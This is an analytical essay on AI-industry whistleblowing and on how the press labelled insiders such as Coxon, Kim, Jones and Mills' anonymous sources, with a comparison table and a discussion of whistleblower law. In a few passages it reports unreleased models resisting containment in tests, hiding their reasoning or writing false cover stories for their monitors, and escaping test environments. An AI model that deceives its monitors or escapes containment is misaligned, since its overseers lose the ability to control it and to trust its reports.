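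Devin Kim joined Elon Musk's company xAI in 2024 and soon had a senior role. In June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California court for retaliation and wrongful discharge. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim alleges that he pressed for safeguards on the company's chatbot, Grok, and that his supervisor, Jimmy Ba, rejected them against Musk's instructions. He also alleges that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to questions about the claims.

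SB 53 took effect in January 2026, too late for Kim. California's older law, section 1102.5, protects reports of legal violations, so his fears about humanity help him only if he can connect them to a breach. His complaint seems to be written with this in mind. It alleges that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from encouraging discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. If a court accepted this argument, section 1102.5 would become considerably more useful to AI staff, because almost any serious accident with an AI system would involve breaking some law. But a court could also decide that a prediction of future lawbreaking is too vague to count as a report of a violation.

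Shortly before he sued, Kim had become president of the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that published the extinction statement. The position gives him a platform and perhaps an interest in publicity, but it is weak evidence about why Ba fired him nine months earlier.

### The July 2026 letter on pacing AI

The largest of these warnings contains almost no opposition to the signers' employers. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026, staff at the main AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were worried about AI systems that design their successors faster than people can understand or control.

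The number of signatures rose for days, so reports of it differ. Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 by 2 August. A copy of the list from the first day, which akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic employees, 330 from OpenAI employees, 191 from Google employees and 62 from Meta employees.

Amodei signed, as did several of his co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI researchers had helped to shape the text. OpenAI also published a statement of support, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). Employees who signed were asking for something that their company's leaders also wanted. This is not whistleblowing by Near and Miceli's definition, because the signatories did not call any of their employers' practices illegitimate.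 Some signatories also had the authority to change those practices.

The statement doesn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many signatories and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The companies wanted the option of slowing down together later, with a neutral party checking that they all had. A company loses little by endorsing that, but its endorsement is still useful to governments that might want to build the tools.

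Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous. This suggests that an executive's signature does not make everyone feel safe giving their names, though some of the 267 may have disliked publicity or worked at companies whose leaders had not signed.

Coxon, Hubinger and Leike signed the July statement about the danger, as did Amodei. Six weeks later, in September, Coxon accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, whereas the statement had avoided making accusations. Jasmine Wang also signed, about two months before OpenAI dismissed her, although nothing connects the two events.

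### The anonymous insiders of November 2026

The sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) revealed more about current AI systems than anyone did in September. More than two dozen people who knew about internal debates at the two companies said that both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely.

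It was already public that stronger models existed, because Anthropic had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. The sources added that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. The sources also described an argument inside the companies about whether to keep future models for internal use only or to stop training new ones.

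These claims concern existing models and tests, unlike Hubinger's estimate, so an auditor could look for the records. But Mills doesn't identify a particular model or test, and a regulator would need to know both.

Anonymity protects the sources but makes their claims harder to assess. Readers cannot tell how many of the two dozen still work at the companies, how many saw the tests themselves, or whether several were repeating one colleague's account. Hubinger gave fewer facts, but he gave them under his own name, so readers could judge the source. But an employee who publicly described an unreleased model's behaviour would very probably be breaking a confidentiality agreement, and American law would offer little protection for telling Axios.

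In the replies that Mills reports, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denied that the models had been hard to control. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even when this cost it money.

### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

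Shane Jones' complaint is useful because it is ordinary. Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, tested the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his spare time in late 2023, though he did not work on it. He found that innocent requests could produce disturbing pictures. Typing "car accident", for example, could produce sexualised images of women beside wrecked cars. Microsoft was offering the tool as an app rated suitable for all ages.

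Jones reported this inside Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI, the maker of the underlying model. He heard nothing back and posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI to withdraw the model. Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete it, and he did. He then wrote to members of Congress. In March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and published the letters. He asked for better safeguards, or at least a warning and an adult rating.

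He followed De George's sequence almost exactly. He could point to a product, a harm, results that anyone could reproduce by entering the same prompts, and a record of complaints to managers before he went outside the company. The FTC could also act on his complaint, because a misleading age rating is a familiar consumer problem. Within days of the letter, Microsoft, where he still worked, blocked several of the prompts he had used.

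The danger Jones warned about was also trivial compared with extinction. A warning fits the traditional idea of whistleblowing much more easily when the harm is small enough to have already happened. Jones could attach the pictures to his letter as evidence. There is no equivalent for a warning about a superintelligence, although a log of a model escaping from a test would come fairly close.

### What followed from facts and from judgements

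Disclosures of fact usually got a specific response. OpenAI dropped its threat to former employees' shares, and Microsoft blocked prompts and withdrew its denial about the tests in India. Warnings that consisted mainly of judgement got publicity, sympathetic replies from executives and, eventually, some attention from legislators. No company stopped training models because Hinton, Leike or Sharma resigned.

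Better documents alone might not have been enough for Coxon, because the successful disclosures also had cheap remedies. Removing a clause from a contract costs an AI company very little, while a pause in training could cost it billions of dollars and let competitors get ahead. Leike's claim about computing power was factual and fairly well supported, but keeping OpenAI's promise would have been expensive, and the company disbanded his team instead. The facts in Mills' article may be a better test, since some of her sources want training to stop.

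The "Right to Warn" signatories offered judgements and revealed almost no facts, but they explained why existing protections did not cover warnings about the risks they feared, and that argument helped to shape later laws and bills. Legislators can use such an argument to decide what the law should cover, even if regulators have nothing to investigate.

The penalties speakers faced depended little on how alarming their warnings were. Hinton and Leike warned about catastrophe and suffered no obvious penalty. The five people dismissed in the disputes described here (Aschenbrenner, Korbak, Wang, Balesni and Kim) had argued about safety inside the company or shared material with outside experts. This partly reflects timing, because a company can't dismiss someone who has already resigned. But it also suggests that companies care more about controlling their information and internal decisions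 than about public talk of extinction, which their own leaders join in.

The table lists well-known cases in order of date, and would not include a dismissal that nobody publicised. The last column covers how speakers described themselves and how others described them.

| Speaker | New information | Wrong or danger alleged | Recipient | Known cost | "Whistleblower"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, May 2023 | None about Google | AI in general; he praised Google | Press and public | None; he was 75 and retiring | He wanted to "sort of blow the whistle" |
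| Jones, March 2024 | Test results | Violent and sexual images from a named product | Managers, OpenAI, Congress, then Microsoft's board and the FTC | Pressure to delete a post | Major headlines called him an engineer |
| Aschenbrenner, April 2024 | An undisclosed security breach | Poor protection against spies | Board members and outside researchers; later a podcast | His job | Sometimes, by others |
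| Kokotajlo, April to June 2024 | Pressure to sign an exit agreement; the Bing tests | Irresponsibility about AGI; a missing safety approval | Press and public | Put about $1.7 million of shares at risk | Often, by the press |
| Leike, May 2024 | His team's shortage of computing power | Neglect of safety at OpenAI | Public, on X | None known | Rarely |
| "Right to Warn", June 2024 | Little in the letter itself | Companies' secrecy and weak oversight | AI companies and the public | Fear of retaliation; six withheld their names | Yes, by the press; not by the signatories in the letter |
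| SEC complainants, June 2024 | Contract terms | Breach of an SEC rule | SEC, then Congress | None known; anonymous | Yes, by their lawyer and by Grassley |
| Sharma, February 2026 | None specific | A world "in peril"; pressure on staff's values | Public, on X | Gave up his job | Rarely |
| Hitzig, February 2026 | Little; OpenAI had announced the advertisements | Future manipulation of users | Press | Gave up her job | Rarely |
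| Kim, lawsuit of June 2026 | His account of rejected safeguards | Future unlawful acts caused by neglect of safety | Managers, then a court | His job, by his account for raising concerns | Not in the Reuters report of the suit |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The breadth of agreement among staff | AI that improves itself too fast; no company accused | US government and the public | None known | No |
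| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, October 2026 | Their account of the dismissals | Retreat from outside monitoring | METR, then OpenAI's safety bodies and the public | Their jobs; the reason is in dispute | Not in the main news reports |
| Mills' sources, November 2026 | Unreleased models that resist control | Danger from existing models; profit ahead of safety | Press | None known; anonymous | Mills calls them "sources" and "insiders" |

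## Who calls these employees whistleblowers, and what the word does

In September Mills' headline called Coxon a whistleblower. Two months later Mills called the people who described unreleased, hard-to-control models "sources" and "insiders", although they had revealed much more than he had. Journalists have no fixed rule for using the word, and neither do the politicians and campaigners who began using it after Coxon resigned.

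### What the first headlines called Coxon

A few headlines from the first days show how much the labels varied, but not how often each was used. Mills had "whistleblower" in her headline but "researcher" in her text. The website of the broadcaster Megyn Kelly did the same in *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path*, which accompanied a long interview with Coxon. Editors write the headlines at many outlets, so the reporters may not have chosen the word.

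Other outlets used his job title. Huamani, whose report PBS carried, called him a researcher. So did the headline on Nolan's Fortune article, though her first sentence called him an engineer. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) did too, but "exposed" implies that somebody had been hiding the fears.

Two technology outlets were less respectful. The Information published *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*, and Gizmodo published *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, which described the thread as "not-at-all breaking news".

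"Researcher" is a neutral description of Coxon. "Whistleblower" suggests that he revealed something, and "doomsayer" that he made a gloomy prediction. He did some of both in his thread, reporting what colleagues say in private and predicting what AI will soon be able to do. The Information combined the two ideas in a headline about what the doomsayer *saw*. But the thread's most famous sentence is about what the people building AI believe, which Coxon learned mostly by listening to them.

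The thread already had a huge audience when Mills published her interview, so the word "whistleblower" does not explain why so many people read it. Coxon told Wired that the thread's wide readership was "basically a question of timing", because AI systems had recently broken out of several test environments.

### What the speakers called themselves

Coxon, Hubinger and Marks do not call themselves whistleblowers in the posts and interviews that news reports quote. Coxon addressed his last post to "lab researchers" and wrote as one of them. Hubinger wrote "we" and defended his employer, and Marks said only that he was writing in a personal capacity.

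Coxon did object to other labels. He told Mills that "the word doom is kind of silly", and told Time that "doomer" was "kind of insane" because anyone could look at what the chief executives had said in public. This is a good defence against the charge of being a crank, but it weakens the case for calling him a whistleblower, because it relies on statements that were already public. Gizmodo reports that he acknowledged he was not revealing secrets about what the industry's leaders believe.

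AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers, does not seem to have taken a public position on whether Coxon is one. Before he resigned, AIWI had been lobbying AI companies to adopt and publish whistleblowing policies, as Transformer reported. That campaign was about how companies treat people who report concerns, and did not require anyone to decide whether a thread on X counts as a report.

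### David Sacks and the share offering

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, called Coxon a whistleblower in the week of Coxon's thread. He wrote on X that Anthropic must pause its planned share offering until someone could investigate the whistleblower's claims. The Next Web reports that Anthropic declined to comment. The word was surprising from Sacks, who in October 2025 had accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it frightened people to get rules that would hold back its competitors. Berrien writes in *AI Insiders Reveal The Nightmare Scenario Keeping Them Up At Night* that Sacks had also dismissed the company's safety alerts as a "sales pitch" and a "scare tactic".

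Sacks could consistently hold both views, because investors should know before they buy whether the staff's fears are well founded or whether the company exaggerated the danger to make its product look powerful.

But calling Coxon a whistleblower made the demand sound much more reasonable. People expect officials to investigate a whistleblower's allegation, but hardly anyone would delay a share sale to investigate a researcher's opinion. An investigator would also have had little to investigate, because Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, and Hubinger had already publicly confirmed what the staff believe.

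Sacks treated Coxon as a witness against Anthropic, but another official in the same administration drew the opposite conclusion from the thread. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, warned against getting caught up in a "doom loop" and described the thread as existing fears gathered in "one well-written tweet". Michael was not friendly to Anthropic either. His department was in a court dispute with the company over limits on military use of its models, and was moving its classified work to other companies.

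Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. Sacks' council gives advice and cannot stop a share sale. The SEC can stop one if the company's registration statement is materially false or misleading. The listing came about two weeks after the midterm elections, although reports in September had expected it shortly before them. Offerings are delayed for many reasons, so the delay is not evidence that Sacks had any effect.

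*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic ended its first day of trading worth about $1.76 trillion. That day, Coxon spoke to demonstrators outside its San Francisco headquarters, where more than 100 people had gathered to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

Someone who wants to stop a stock offering doesn't need a whistleblower. *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public* (Scherer, 2026) cites the footnotes of the company's own accounts, which disclose nearly $900 billion in spending commitments, a figure an official could check in minutes.

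Anthropic had warned investors that it might face the kind of trouble Sacks caused. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's statement that its position on safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

### What supporters and campaigners use the word for

People who believe the warnings use "whistleblower" to say that the speakers are brave and know something that outsiders don't. Berrien writes that top researchers are "publicly blowing the whistle on their own companies", and includes several who still worked at those companies. Among them were Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who wrote in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down, and Anna Wang of Anthropic, who wrote that nobody has "a viable scientific plan" for containing AI that improves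 itself.

The word "whistleblower" implies courage, which is fair, because these people criticised a powerful industry under their own names while it employed them. It also implies inside knowledge, which is only partly fair. Mills describes Coxon as one of several people who have seen AI's most advanced capabilities up close and "are warning that what they saw could end humanity". Coxon had seen models notice that someone was testing them, which he told her was now "just a daily fact" of the work, but he did not tell her that he had seen a model that could end humanity.

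Campaigners also use the word to argue for new laws. Public Citizen's *Concerns over AI Corporations’ Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch* quotes J.B. Branch, who directs the American campaign group's AI policy work: "Believe the researchers and whistleblowers". Branch wanted Congress to regulate AI safety. The phrase doesn't specify whether Coxon is a researcher or a whistleblower.

Branch also accused AI companies of having "covered up" security incidents. Whistleblowers often make this kind of allegation, but Coxon did not. Coxon cited the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed. A reader who knows only that whistleblowers have come forward could easily assume that they exposed a cover-up.

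Campaigners for employee protection have a more practical reason to use the word. Congress has protected whistleblowers in nuclear power and aviation for decades, so legislators who protect *AI whistleblowers* would be extending a familiar kind of law. This helps explain how Grassley could recruit senators from both parties when most AI legislation had stalled. His bill uses the word broadly, but it doesn't cover warnings posted on X.

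### Treating the same employees as company representatives

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, read the September posts very differently. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he calls Hubinger and Marks "representatives of an American company" who say they are building a weapon of mass destruction and are "bragging about it".

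On this reading, the employees represent their companies and share the blame, so their posts are a confession or a threat. A whistleblower would instead be accusing the company and would get credit for speaking. Newport has some grounds for this, because Hubinger is a senior manager who wrote "we" and said that the company was trying its best. American courts also sometimes treat employees' statements as their employer's. Under the federal rules of evidence, what employees say about their work while they still have the job can be used against the company, even if nobody authorised it. Hubinger's sentence about the missing plan would probably qualify. Marks' post might too, even though he said he was writing in a personal capacity. Coxon had already resigned when he posted, so the rule probably would not cover his thread.

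But Newport overstates what they wrote. He says they declared that they have "no interest in stopping", and neither of them did. Marks explained why companies carry on, and Hubinger had signed the July statement asking for the means to slow the industry down. Both described a situation that worried them, which suggests they weren't bragging.

### Whether the warnings were marketing

Critics suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that only the largest companies could afford. Axios summarises this suspicion, which is older than Coxon's thread. The critics reason that if AI might kill everyone, it must be extremely powerful, so investors might want to own some of it. On this view, Coxon's thread was free advertising shortly before one of the largest share offerings in history.

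Coxon's main reply is that he gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving before they vested. He told Mills, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". A Fortune columnist (2026) thought this protected him from any accusation that he stood to make millions.

The reply is strong because he could have had both the money and the attention by waiting until November, resigning with vested shares and posting the same thread. His choice is good evidence that he believed what he wrote, but not that the forecast is correct.

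Coxon could still have a financial motive. Mills reports that he still owns shares in OpenAI, so he would gain if talk of extinction made every AI company look more valuable. But he wrote that OpenAI was behaving irresponsibly and that the world might need a temporary ban on improving models, and a shareholder would be unlikely to expect a profit from saying that. He may also have gained professionally. Gizmodo reports that he was considering independent commentary or a job at an auditing or transparency organisation, and remarks that he had more options than a week earlier.

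The argument about shares doesn't help Hubinger or Marks, who presumably still had a financial interest in Anthropic. Their best defence is what they wrote, because a company that sells itself as the careful one gains little when its head of alignment science says it has no plan for the problem he works on. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, an analysis for public relations staff, treats the episode as a failure for Anthropic. It argues that a company can usually manage a critic who leaves, but that colleagues who publicly agree with the critic are a much bigger problem.

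Steele's post is also hard to explain as marketing for Anthropic, because she worked for its main competitor. Anthropic did not use extinction as a selling point with investors either.

The suspicion is more plausible as an explanation of how companies have talked about risk over several years. Executives can sincerely fear a technology and also notice that the fear attracts talented staff, investors and invitations from governments. That would give outsiders a reason to discount what the companies say about danger, but it would not mean that an employee who accuses them of recklessness is promoting them.

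### Whether campaigners coordinated the resignation

Other critics suspected that opponents outside Anthropic had organised the warning to attack the company. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that Anthropic was using the warning to market itself. By November some safety campaigners had openly turned against the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

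There is evidence of planning. Coxon gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted, and ContentGrip calls the result a "hybrid launch", in which his own statement and the newspaper's report reinforced each other. Kokotajlo's interview with Joe Rogan, whose podcast has one of the largest audiences in the world, came out the same day. Groups worried about AI had also been learning to reach a mass audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that they sponsored social media posts, worked with popular video makers and ran an eight-week fellowship for experienced creators.

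Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, discussed these suspicions within days in his newsletter, Interconnects. He thought Coxon had coordinated with the media opportunistically, but he saw no mass political campaign. He guessed that Coxon had told safety groups about his plan in group chats, perhaps that morning, and asked them to spread the word, which Lambert called normal practice. He thought politicians then joined in because the issue was getting more attention, and that nobody involved knew how far the thread would spread.

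Lambert's defence of Coxon's sincerity is more credible because he disagrees with the warning. He thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, and that many staff at the leading labs, especially Anthropic, are out of touch. He still believes Coxon acted "genuinely and with good intentions", and that many employees share his views. But Lambert was guessing about the group chats, and he wrote two weeks before the most serious allegation appeared.

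That allegation came on 24 September from Pirate Wires, a technology news outlet, whose summary was copied to an online forum by SmokingJoe (2026) in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. According to the summary, Coxon had insisted that he was not working with any outside organisation, but unnamed sources said that his interviews were being booked by DEY., a public relations firm with many clients in AI safety. One source added that DEY. had also booked interviews, coinciding with Coxon's announcement, for Nate Soares, who is well known for arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone.

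The next day the conservative site RedState put "whistleblower" in quotation marks in the headline *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026). The article presented the new reporting as contradicting Coxon's denial. "Receipts" overstates the evidence, because the Pirate Wires summary cites people and not documents.

If DEY. booked interviews only after the thread had spread, Coxon may have needed help with many requests, and an earlier denial could have been true when he made it. Only one source supports the claim that DEY. booked Soares in advance. If it did, somebody at the firm probably knew when Coxon would speak.

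Professional help would not make the warning false or stop Coxon from being a whistleblower. Frances Haugen gave documents to the Wall Street Journal for a long series of articles before she revealed her name. A communications firm run by a former White House spokesman advised her. People still call her a whistleblower because the documents came from inside Facebook.

A false denial would do more harm, because some of Coxon's claims depend on his word. For example, he wrote that executives sound calmer in public than in private, but he didn't name any of them. His claim that the staff's fears are sincere doesn't depend on his word alone, since Hubinger and Marks said the same under their own names. Their agreement doesn't disprove coordination, which would also lead people to agree in public. But the head of alignment science had been publishing his views for years, which a publicist couldn't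 easily have arranged.

### Why motive rarely settles the matter in law

Even if Coxon wanted fame or was helping a campaign, as the critics say, that would make little difference under most modern whistleblower laws. Protection depends on what the person disclosed, who received it, and whether the belief was reasonable.

British law used to be stricter about motive. An administrator named Street accused the manager of her advice centre of fraud and other misconduct. A tribunal accepted that she reasonably believed her allegations, but found that she had made them out of personal antagonism towards the manager. In 2004 the Court of Appeal upheld the decision that she was not protected, because she had not acted in "good faith".

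Parliament removed the good-faith condition in 2013. Bad faith can now reduce a British worker's compensation by up to a quarter, but it no longer defeats the claim. In 2012, the US Congress provided that a federal employee's motive for making a disclosure cannot exclude it from protection. The preamble to the EU's Whistleblower Directive states that motives should be irrelevant. The SEC goes furthest, since it pays people to report and so accepts money as a motive.

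The change makes sense because a bad motive doesn't make a danger smaller. If an evaluator who resents losing a promotion to a rival reports, out of spite, that a model broke out of its test environment in 14 of 50 runs, the regulator still needs to know about those runs. A motive test also gives the company an incentive to investigate the employee instead of the report.

Motive still matters under a few legal tests, including the British rules on going public and the criteria of the European Court of Human Rights. A court can also treat motive as evidence about whether the employee honestly believed the report. If an employee invented a danger to hurt a manager, the claim fails because the employee did not believe the report.

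Nothing in the evidence suggests that Anthropic arranged the posts as marketing, and Coxon's accusation would be a very strange thing for it to commission. If Anthropic had arranged them, a case these laws do not address, the speakers would have been doing publicity for their employer, and nobody would call them whistleblowers, whatever their private motives.

### Whether the label makes a speaker more credible

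ContentGrip attributes Coxon's credibility to the shares he gave up and the colleagues who agreed with him. This publicist's opinion is plausible but not based on measurement. An experiment could isolate the effect of the label by showing people the same thread, randomly describing its writer as a whistleblower, a researcher or a doomsayer, and asking how much they believed each claim.

The headlines can't replace such an experiment because the outlets' readers already differed before they saw the word. Regular RedState readers would probably disagree with regular Axios readers about Coxon even if both sites used the same label.

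In July 2013 Quinnipiac University asked American voters whether Edward Snowden was more of a whistleblower or a traitor, and 55 per cent chose whistleblower while 34 per cent chose traitor. The poll shows that "whistleblower" was the favourable choice, but not whether the word improved anyone's opinion of him or whether people chose it because they already approved.

The label can also work against the person it describes. Readers expect a whistleblower to reveal a secret, and may be disappointed when there isn't one, as Gizmodo's writer was. They also tend to imagine someone acting alone, so having a publicist looks scandalous. If newspapers had described Coxon as a researcher who resigned in protest, the report about DEY. would have been a much smaller story.

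### Broad and narrow use of the word

People who favour broad use want insiders to speak about dangers that the law does not yet address. If the word covers only crimes and hidden facts, an engineer who thinks a lawful release could kill people may conclude they have nothing to report. Under a broad definition, the danger itself would be enough to justify a report. New York and Britain already protect some reports of this kind, so it would be odd to deny that the people who make them are whistleblowers.

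Using the word broadly also gives credit to people who take risks without revealing a secret. Hubinger and Marks could have stayed silent, and agreeing with Coxon in public might have damaged their careers. If newspapers save the word for people with documents, they give less credit to employees who confirm an uncomfortable truth under their own names.

But the September events give little support to the idea that people need the word "whistleblower" before they will speak. Hubinger and Marks replied to Coxon on the night he posted, before Mills' headline appeared. More likely reasons were the seriousness of the danger, their agreement with Coxon and perhaps confidence that Anthropic would not punish them.

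Reserving "whistleblower" for insiders who disclose information keeps a useful distinction. When Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February, Gizmodo asked whether he would now act "as a whistleblower" by sharing information. Its writer evidently didn't consider resigning with a warning to be whistleblowing. When the word is used this way, readers know to look for facts that somebody can check. If it covers every alarming statement by an insider, readers learn only that an employee is worried, and a person with records of a dangerous test has no word to set their disclosure apart.

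The more serious objection to using the word broadly is that it could mislead employees about the law. An engineer at a San Francisco lab who reads that Coxon is a whistleblower, and knows that whistleblowers are legally protected, might reasonably assume that a similar post would be protected. It almost certainly would not be, and the engineer, unlike Coxon, would still be employed and could be fired for it.

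A reporter could easily prevent this mistake by adding one sentence saying that American law mostly protects private-sector employees who report to officials or managers, not those who post online. That sentence would be more useful to a worried engineer than a debate about the headline.

Legislators and journalists also don't have to use the word in the same way. A broad definition in a statute protects people, and the requirement of reasonable belief limits abuse. Using the word broadly in a headline protects no one and may lead readers to expect a secret that does not exist. It is therefore probably best for the law to define the word broadly and for journalists to use it fairly narrowly. An employee who tells a regulator about a lawful but dangerous training run should have a whistleblower's rights, while a newspaper describing a thread like Coxon's can say that a researcher resigned,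 accused two companies of recklessness and reported what colleagues say in private.
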